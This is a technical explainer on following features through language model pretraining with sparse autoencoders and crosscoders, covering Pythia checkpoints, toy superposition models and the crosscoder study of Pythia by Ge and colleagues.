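# Tracking how features form during language model pretraining

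## Features, checkpoints and the problem of following one through training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its weights are a large set of numbers that start out random. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts them a little at a time over billions or trillions of tokens. Most research into the insides of these networks starts after pretraining. Feature tracking instead uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that some developers save during pretraining. Researchers follow individual concepts in the network's internal state from one checkpoint to the next to learn when a concept appears, whether the network keeps representing it in the same way, and whether it lasts.

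Tests of behaviour answer part of this. Running the same grammar test on every checkpoint shows roughly when the model began to match verbs to their subjects, but not how the network came to represent the concept. For that reason, *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines the model's internal state instead. The work is young, and the models studied are mostly open ones with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. It is not yet known whether the findings carry over to those systems.

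### Directions in activation space

For every token it processes, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. The list has 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B, two models from a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

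A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. In Pythia-1B, for instance, Bayazit and colleagues found a direction that corresponds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". The activation has a sizeable component along the direction on tokens with that property and a component close to zero on other tokens.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has use for far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between features. For example, three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart in a plane, can represent three properties. If a token has only the first property, its activation equals the first arrow.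 Measured along either of the other arrows, that activation gives −0.5 instead of 0, but a rule that ignores negative values recovers the right answer. If a token has two of the properties, its activation is the sum of their arrows, and each of the two measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as tokens seldom have many properties at once.

As a result, a single entry of an activation means little on its own, because it takes part in many features and so responds to many unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

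### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for taking superposition apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations at one place from a few directions at a time. The set of directions is its dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic form as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

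Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version. The code $z$ has one entry for each unit of the dictionary, or latent, and ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and $z_i$ sets how much of it to add. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Fitting the autoencoder means lowering the loss

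$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so that each activation has to make do with a handful of latents.

Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature of the model, but nothing in this loss refers to meaning, so they check afterwards by looking at the tokens on which the latent is active. A latent is therefore only evidence of a feature. The penalty also shrinks entries of the code that ought to stay large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. They fitted a dictionary of 16 million latents to GPT-4, whereas dictionaries in tracking studies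 usually have tens of thousands.

### Why two dictionaries do not line up

If a researcher fits one autoencoder to an early checkpoint and another to a late one, latent 4,017 in the first generally won't correspond to latent 4,017 in the second. The numbering is arbitrary, because reordering an autoencoder's latents the same way in the encoder and decoder doesn't change what it computes. The researcher therefore has to match latents by similarity. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

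That doesn't settle the matter, because two dictionaries for the same activations don't always hold the same directions in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same sequence, and changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). In Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, 42% were shared between two seeds. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in Pythia-160M appeared in only one dictionary.

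Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One latent in the Pythia-160M pair responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic test rated that description highly, yet the latent's nearest partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Both dictionaries came from the same model, but had they come from two checkpoints, a researcher would have concluded that the model had lost a concept during training. At 42% overlap, a researcher comparing Pythia-160M with itself would count 58% of its features as vanished and the same number as new.

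The size of the problem depends on how the dictionaries are fitted. Paulo and Belrose got more overlap from smaller dictionaries, longer fitting and the older L1 penalty, and less from TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a milder problem with 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though they compared only decoder vectors, which is an easier test. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones), and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Together they lay in much the same region of activation space in every run, but their individual directions within it differed.

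An unmatched latent need not mean that the model has lost information, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to follow that latent through training. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied how many activations an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B was trained on and compared each result with a reference fitted on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with a small fraction of the data, but the rate of strict one-to-one matches with the reference's latents was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

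### One dictionary for several sources

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described a dictionary that makes the matching step unnecessary. They designed the crosscoder to compare the layers of one model, then different models, and called their write-up a preliminary note. Checkpoints can take the place of layers without any change to the mathematics. Let $x^c$ be the activation at checkpoint $c$ for a given token. The crosscoder computes

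$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\, x^{c} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{c} = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder, and the sum of their outputs gives a single code $z$ for the token. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which turns that one code back into the checkpoint's activation. Writing $d_i^c$ for the decoder vector of latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$, the loss is

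$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \lVert x^{c} - \hat{x}^{c} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{c} \sum_{i} z_i \,\lVert d_i^{c} \rVert_2$$

The penalty now weights each code entry by the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, every decoder vector has length 1 by convention, so the code alone gives the strength of a feature. A crosscoder's decoder vectors can have any length, so without the weighting, training could reduce the penalty by making the code tiny and the decoder vectors huge. With the weighting, longer decoder vectors increase the penalty, and a latent that is no use at some checkpoint ends up with a decoder vector near zero there. For this reason, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) treats the length, or decoder norm, as the strength of the feature at that checkpoint.

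A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes between checkpoints, as an example with two-dimensional activations shows. Suppose the model marks French text at both an early checkpoint A and a late checkpoint B. A French token moves the activation along $(1, 0)$ at A and along $(1.8, 2.4)$ at B. The crosscoder can represent this with one latent that has those two decoder vectors. Consider a token whose activations are $(2, 0)$ at A and $(3.6, 4.8)$ at B. With encoder vectors $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0.12, 0.16)$, the contributions are 0.8 and 1.2, so the code is 2, and multiplying each decoder vector by 2 reconstructs both activations exactly. The decoder norms are 1 and 3, so the feature has grown threefold. The cosine between the decoder vectors is 0.6, so the feature has also turned by about 53 degrees. Two separate autoencoders would have had unit decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6,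 0.8)$. Their similarity of 0.6 is below the 0.7 threshold, so they would have counted as two unrelated features.

For a pair of checkpoints, the relative decoder norm puts the comparison of strengths into one number between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the latent matters only at A, a value near 1 means it matters only at B, and 0.5 means it matters equally at both. The French latent's value is 3/4. Only these ratios are meaningful, because doubling a latent's code and halving all its decoder vectors leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues also rescaled each source's activations before fitting so that all sources counted about equally. After this rescaling, a decoder vector's norm measures strength relative to the typical activation at that checkpoint.

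In a crosscoder, a latent counts as the same feature at checkpoints A and B because it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this choice with earlier work, in which a feature kept its identity only while its direction stayed the same. Defining features by their inputs also makes it possible to detect when a feature's direction rotates.

The French example shows one weakness of this choice. Two latents could replace the single one: one with $(1, 0)$ at A and nothing at B, the other with nothing at A and $(1.8, 2.4)$ at B. The reconstruction is just as good. Leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty for the token is $2 \times (1 + 3) = 8$ with the single latent and $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 8$ with the pair. So this loss does nothing to prevent temporal splitting, in which two latents take turns representing one concept that rotates. Ge and colleagues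 argue that the split is discouraged because it wastes a place in a dictionary of limited size. Lindsey and colleagues considered another weighting, the square root of the summed squares of the norms, which gives a penalty of about 6.3 for the single latent and 8 for the pair, and so favours merging. They kept the plain sum, which suits a search for latents that belong to one source.

Their trial on Claude 3 Sonnet, with a million latents for the model before and after fine-tuning, found three clear clusters of relative norms. One contained latents shared by both versions, and each of the other two contained between four and five thousand latents exclusive to one version. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to be polysemantic and active on many tokens. A relative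 norm of 0 or 1 is therefore a reason to examine a latent closely, but is weak evidence by itself that a concept appeared or disappeared.

Fitting a crosscoder to all checkpoints together gives latent 4,017 one identity throughout the run, but a second fit with a different random seed could still divide up the same space differently.

### Three ways to keep a feature's identity

The joint dictionary is one way to address the numbering problem. Ge and colleagues applied it to 32 checkpoints of Pythia. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted it to the model's output weights in *Learning to Read Out* because they judged matching separate dictionaries too error-prone. The method takes a lot of computation. In Lindsey and colleagues' layer experiments, crosscoders needed about twice as much as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

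Other researchers initialise the dictionary for one checkpoint with the trained dictionary from a neighbouring checkpoint, so that a latent has a good chance of keeping its index and meaning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, used this idea to follow features through fine-tuning. However, some of the continuity may come from the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose give an example in which another group matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, but the autoencoders turned out to have all used the same random seed.

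The remaining option is to fit a dictionary to each checkpoint separately and match the latents afterwards, by their directions or by the tokens on which they are active. This keeps the dictionaries independent but does nothing to reduce the seed problem.

### Where the checkpoints come from

All three need a training run with saved copies of the model, and Pythia is the usual source. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They then trained all eight again on a version without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same data in the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers just under 300 billion.

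Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (the untrained network), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. EleutherAI added the early checkpoints when it trained the suite a second time; according to its *Pythia-70M* model card, the first release lacked them. Eleven of the 154 therefore fall in the first 0.4% of training. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens. This gap is awkward because He and colleagues date a reorganisation of Pythia's output weights to between 0.4% and 1.1% of the run. Some Pythia models also come with nine further training runs from different random seeds, including the 14-million and 410-million-weight models that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines. With these runs, researchers can test whether a feature's history is due to the architecture and data or is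 particular to one run.

Few other model families have checkpoints from so early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes the Mistral project's GPT-2 models, which have 117 and 345 million weights and were trained with several seeds. They have checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 20, 40 and onwards, with about half a million tokens per step. Bayazit and colleagues also used checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model, starting at 550 million tokens, and of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), starting at 2 billion.

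Newer suites are larger, but most have sparser checkpoints early in training. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* was made for this purpose and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000. But at roughly 2.1 million tokens a step, its first interval covers the whole span of Pythia's eleven earliest checkpoints. It also comes from a rerun that began with the official model's step-0 weights but did not reproduce the official run exactly. The OLMo 3 (2025) series in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also goes straight from step 0 to step 1,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, at intervals of about 20 billion tokens, or more than 9,000 Pythia steps. Those intervals are adequate for benchmark scores but too long to catch a feature forming early.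 The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, for which checkpoints are promised from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These would suit a comparison of stages better than a close look at the first billion tokens.

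## Toy networks whose features are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the features that Pythia represents, so if a crosscoder shows a concept appearing early in training, researchers can't check that date independently. Toy networks make this check possible. A researcher makes up a set of features, generates artificial data from them and trains a very small network on the data. The network's weights then show how strongly it represents each feature, and in which direction, at every training step.

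Most work of this kind builds on the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

### A network that compresses and restores a list of features

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

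$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden activation, $W$ is a matrix with one column per feature, and $b$ is a list of constant offsets, or biases. Column $W_i$ is the direction that the network uses for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature fully and close to 0 if the network ignores it. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

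in which the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by giving each of the $m$ most important features its own perpendicular direction and dropping the rest. The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Suppose a network has two features and one hidden dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$. The two features then point in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. The input $(0.8, 0)$ gives $h = 0.8$, and multiplying by $W^\top$ gives $(0.8, -0.8)$. The ReLU turns the negative value into 0, so the output is exactly right. The output is wrong only when both features are active. For example, $(0.8, 0.5)$ gives $h = 0.3$ and the output $(0.3, 0)$, which is off by 0.5 on each feature.

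The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected loss is $p^2/3$ for the antipodal pair and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for the network that drops a feature. The pair does better when $p$ is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and found that the learned arrangement changed abruptly as these values varied.

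The same pattern held with more features. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when the data was dense. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon.

### How much of a dimension a feature takes up

The length of $W_i$ shows whether the network represents a feature, but not whether the feature shares its direction with others. For that, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

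$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. The numerator is the strength of the feature. The denominator adds up how much of every feature lies along its direction.

In a pentagon of arrows of length 1, each arrow has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees. The cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is therefore

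$$1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5$$

and each feature has a dimensionality of $1/2.5 = 2/5$. The five together account for exactly the two available dimensions. In an antipodal pair the denominator is $1 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so each feature gets 1/2. A feature with a direction to itself gets 1, and one that the network ignores gets 0. Lengthening all the arrows equally changes nothing, because the factor cancels.

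A feature's dimensionality can change while its strength stays the same. If a feature has a dimension to itself and the network later places a second feature opposite it, the first feature's arrow can keep a length of 1 while the feature's dimensionality falls from 1 to 1/2. The decoder norm would not reflect that change, so Ge and colleagues also estimate total feature dimensionality in Pythia.

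When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be partly specific to these toy networks.

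### Jumps and rearrangements during training

Most of the 2022 study concerns fully trained networks, and it treats training as "a brief detour" with two observations.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature against the training step for a run with many identical features. All the features ended up in antipodal pairs, but during training the dimensionality of some jumped from one value to another, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these, but one plotted run of a toy network is weak evidence for that.

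A related experiment suggests why features might change suddenly instead of gradually. Researchers trained separate networks to represent five features in two dimensions, making one feature rarer in the data from one network to the next. At first the pentagon formed by the features stretched smoothly, and the other four moved into the space that the rare one gave up. When the rare feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs, each made of features pointing in opposite directions, and left out the rare feature. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, had trouble moving between the two arrangements and often settled in the worse one. Although these networks were not stages of one training run, they show that a small difference in how often a feature occurs can decide whether a network represents it.

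The other observation concerns six features in three dimensions, divided into two sets of three that are always active together. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and matching a simple movement of the arrows. Early on, the network found a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, which keeps the few perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Later it moved to a better arrangement that relies on the ReLU. In the run shown, the arrows ended as an octahedron, with one feature from each set at opposite ends of each of its three perpendicular axes. This suits the data because features that occur together are perpendicular and do not interfere, while features at opposite ends of an axis are seldom active together. Other runs took different routes to the same result.

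In this example the arrows moved a long way, but each feature kept the same meaning because the researchers had fixed it in the data. A method that identifies features by their direction could lose track of them during such a rearrangement, while a crosscoder could in principle follow them throughout.

Rotating every column of the toy network's $W$ by the same amount leaves its outputs unchanged, so rotation affects what the network computes only when it changes the angles between features. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses the network's transitions with Bayesian statistics.

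The data in these experiments come from the same distribution throughout training. Features can therefore form and rearrange suddenly without a change in the training data or a new skill that builds on an earlier one. These experiments don't show how often this happens in language models.

### Which features come first

The experiments on importance and sparsity show which features a network represents at the end of training. Elhage and colleagues did not measure the order in which features form, so the results do not establish whether the most important ones form first.

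Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, did. Their network learns to multiply each of 1,024 input features by a fixed target coefficient $a_i$. Feature $i$ occurs with a probability proportional to $i^{-a}$, so that low-numbered features are common and high-numbered ones are rare. If the network has room for every feature, the learned coefficient at time $t$ is

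$$s_i(t) = a_i\,\big(1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, and $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-a}$. The time needed to reach any given fraction of the target therefore grows as $i^{a}$. With $a = 1.1$, feature 100 takes about 160 times as long as feature 1. By a time of 1,000 (steps multiplied by learning rate), the network had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features.

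In the equation, only a feature's frequency affects how fast it is learned, while the target $a_i$ sets the final value of its coefficient. Chen and colleagues describe this as learning features in descending order of importance, which matches the order of frequency because common features also have larger targets in this set-up. All the coefficients start moving at once, but those of rare features move more slowly.

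The order disappeared when the researchers forced the features through a bottleneck of, for example, 512 dimensions. The error on each of the 1,024 features fell at about the same rate. In the middle of training the loss was roughly proportional to $1/t$, however common or important the features were. For $a = 1.1$ and equal targets, theory predicts that the loss falls much more slowly without the bottleneck, in proportion to $t^{-0.09}$. The bottleneck's advantage is temporary, because a narrow network cannot restore every feature exactly, so its loss eventually levels off. Chen and colleagues have not derived the $1/t$ rate.

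The design partly explains this result. The bottleneck is a random projection that stays fixed during training and gives every feature an arrow of the same length. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, training adjusts the arrows, so common or important features can take up more room. A language model's representations are also learned, and Chen and colleagues leave open how learned embeddings would compare with random ones. Their result still shows that superposition can remove the expected order of learning, from common features to rare ones, so it is not safe to assume that order.

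Chance, rather than frequency or importance, can determine whether a network represents a feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the 2022 model with 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features fell into two groups, one with arrows of substantial length and one with almost none. Since the features were identical, only chance could decide which group each one joined. A feature missing from one training run is therefore not necessarily less useful than the features that are present. Above a critical width, the network represented all of them. For $n$ features with $\bar{E}$ active on average, that width grows roughly as $\bar{E} \log(n/\bar{E})$. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the common ones were more likely to get an arrow. They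 examined networks only after 30,000 training steps, so their results do not show when the groups separate.

Training settings also affect how much superposition a toy network has. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) controls it with weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero.

### When strength and usefulness diverge

Tracking studies date a feature by its strength, but experiments on other small networks show that this can mislead. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studies plain feed-forward networks that learn an easy feature and a hard one. The hidden units that first carried the most information about the easy feature ended up carrying the most about the hard one. As the network learned the hard feature, the easy feature also came to account for more of the variation in those units.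 A feature can therefore grow stronger in the activations because the network is learning something else. When the network learned the hard feature first, that feature was stronger at first, but the easy one soon overtook it.

Features can also form at different times than the loss curve suggests. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studies models trained on tasks such as addition, multiplication and graph search, whose useful intermediate results are known in advance. It tests for each result with a linear probe, a simple readout trained to recover one quantity from the activations. Some results became readable while the loss was still flat or falling slowly, before the sudden improvement on the task, and checkpoints from individual runs confirmed this. Many of these "quiet" features became harder to read after the improvement. This decline appears in a comparison of separate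 runs of different lengths, so it is weaker evidence that a feature vanishes within a single run.

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) measures the features of a toy network as the network learns a series of tasks. At each step, the researchers feed in one feature by itself and record the length of the resulting activation and how much the other features overlap with it. They relate both quantities to how fast the network forgets the feature. The length plays the same role as a crosscoder's decoder norm, but it is measured without a dictionary.

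### Testing dictionaries against the right answer

Toy data can also test the tools for finding features. Researchers usually do this without a toy network. They draw a set of random directions, add up a few of them at a time to make artificial activations, fit a sparse autoencoder to those activations and check how many of the original directions it finds.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders on 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with the autoencoder's size and sparsity set to the correct values. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the setting where features had constant statistics. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to real features.

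Independent features are easier to recover, but features of language are seldom independent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when two known features tend to occur together, the latent for one absorbs part of the other's direction, or a negative part if they tend not to occur together. Nested features are also hard to recover. Any text about dogs is also about animals, so the narrower feature never appears without the broader one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, fitted 200 autoencoders to data with nested features, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical latent had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and the codes had about ten times too many active entries. These fits cover ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so the failure may not extend to all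 of them.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network represents correlated features in perpendicular directions if it has room, and side by side if it doesn't. With even less room, it merges two of them into a single direction that represents their sum. If something similar happens in a language model, an autoencoder that finds one latent for two concepts could be describing the network correctly.

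*SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a more realistic standard test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees of broader and narrower features. The benchmark also scores how well each latent detects its closest true feature, by comparing the inputs on which each is active. This is useful for checking crosscoders, which define a feature by its inputs.

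Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran the closest test of a crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They created 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions and two artificial "models". Most concepts occurred in both models, but 51 occurred only in model A and 51 only in model B. The directions in model B were a random linear transformation of those in A, so a shared concept had a different direction in each model. A latent counted as a recovery if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true direction, and as exclusive to one model if its relative decoder norm was below 0.2 or above 0.8.

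If model A stands for an early checkpoint and model B for a late one, a concept found only in B corresponds to a feature that emerged between them. Standard crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later in their own training than the shared ones, and missed many of them when the dictionary was small. They also labelled some shared concepts as exclusive, which in a tracking study would look like a feature emerging or disappearing. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's decoder vectors there at zero. This change recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives.

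Nobody appears to have published a test in which a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder is fitted at successive checkpoints of a network's training and scored against features known in advance. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) plots the recovery of known features "throughout training", but this refers to the dictionary's training, and the features stay fixed. Jiralerspong and Bricken compare two sets of fully formed concepts.

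Testing a crosscoder against known features looks feasible. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, $W$ gives the true direction and strength of every feature at every training step, including when features jump. A researcher could save $W$ during training, fit a crosscoder to the hidden activations, and compare its decoder norms with the true strengths. This would show how often the crosscoder misdates a feature's appearance or splits a feature that has only rotated. Neither error rate is known yet, even for the simplest network.

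## One crosscoder fitted to 32 checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to Pythia and followed tens of thousands of latents from the untrained network to the end of pretraining, though they had no list of the model's true features to check against. They believe they were the first to use crosscoders for this purpose, and their study appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They conclude that most features begin to form at about step 1,000 and that complex ones tend to come later. They also divide pretraining into two phases, in which the model first learns simple statistics of text and then builds features.

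### Checkpoints, layers and dictionary sizes

The memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154. They kept all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000, which cover the first 6% of the run, and added four between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. The selection therefore covers early training much more closely than late training, where neighbouring checkpoints are on average almost 14,000 steps, or about 29 billion tokens, apart.

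The main crosscoders read the output of a middle layer, layer 6 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B. The crosscoders for Pythia-160M had between 6,144 and 98,304 latents, which is 8 to 128 times the number of entries in an activation. Pythia-6.9B had only one size, 32,768 latents, or 8 times the number of entries, probably because larger crosscoders would have needed too many computing resources. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model, and the one for Pythia-6.9B has about 8.6 billion.

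Ge and colleagues fitted all the crosscoders on 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of text from many kinds of sources. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they first rescaled the activations, so decoder norms are again relative strengths.

### A gate and a penalty that use the decoder norm

Ge and colleagues replaced the ReLU and L1 penalty of the basic crosscoder, because that combination produces many weak activations that are mostly noise. In place of ReLU they used JumpReLU, which sets a code entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training adjusts for each latent. But all checkpoints share one code. As He and colleagues explain, a threshold on the code alone would make a latent active for a given token at every checkpoint or at none. Ge and colleagues therefore multiply the code by the decoder norm before applying the threshold:

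$$f_i^{c} = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i\,\lVert d_i^{c}\rVert_2 > t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the shared code entry and $d_i^c$ the decoder vector, as before, and $t_i$ is the latent's threshold. Suppose the French latent from the earlier example, with decoder norms of 1 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a late one, has a threshold of 2. A token with a code of 4 contributes 4 at the early checkpoint and 12 at the late one, so the latent is active at both. A token with a code of 1 contributes 1 and 3, so the latent is active only at the late checkpoint.

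This gate also keeps latents from going permanently dead at some checkpoints. As a side effect, a latent that is absent from a checkpoint keeps a small decoder norm there instead of zero, so deciding when a feature is present requires a cut-off.

The new penalty has two parts. For each latent and checkpoint, the first part estimates how often the latent is active in a batch of $B$ tokens, and the second makes frequent use more expensive:

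$$\omega_i^{c} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}\tanh\!\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{c}\rVert_2\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_{i} \omega_i^{c}\Big(1+\frac{\omega_i^{c}}{\omega_0}\Big)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a contribution of 1 adds about 0.76 to the sum, 3 adds 0.995, and 30 adds almost exactly 1. An L1 penalty would add 1, 3 and 30, so it would keep pushing strong contributions down. With tanh, $\omega$ is roughly the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active. The factor in brackets sets the penalty for each use. Compared with a very rare latent, this penalty is twice as large when $\omega$ equals the constant $\omega_0$ and ten times as large at $9\omega_0$.

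The second part penalizes the dictionary for representing anything active on a large share of all tokens. If Pythia has a real feature of that kind, this crosscoder will tend to miss it or split it up, which affects what the study can detect early in training.

### What the decoder norm measures

The crosscoders explained between about 78% and 90% of the variance in the activations, with 50 to 120 latents active per token on average. Larger dictionaries did better on both measures. Ge and colleagues also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint with the same settings. Although each autoencoder had only one checkpoint to fit, the crosscoder's reconstruction and sparsity were comparable at every checkpoint, and it had a slightly better trade-off between the two on the final one. This may be because the crosscoder computes the code for a token from all 32 activations, while an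 autoencoder uses only one. Sharing a code across checkpoints therefore does little harm to reconstruction. The comparison is weaker evidence that the latents match Pythia's features, since autoencoders on toy data can reconstruct well and still recover almost none of the true directions.

Ge and colleagues interpret the decoder norm as strength because the penalty shrinks decoder vectors at checkpoints where a latent isn't useful. Only the ratios between a latent's norms across checkpoints are meaningful, so they divide each plotted curve by its maximum.

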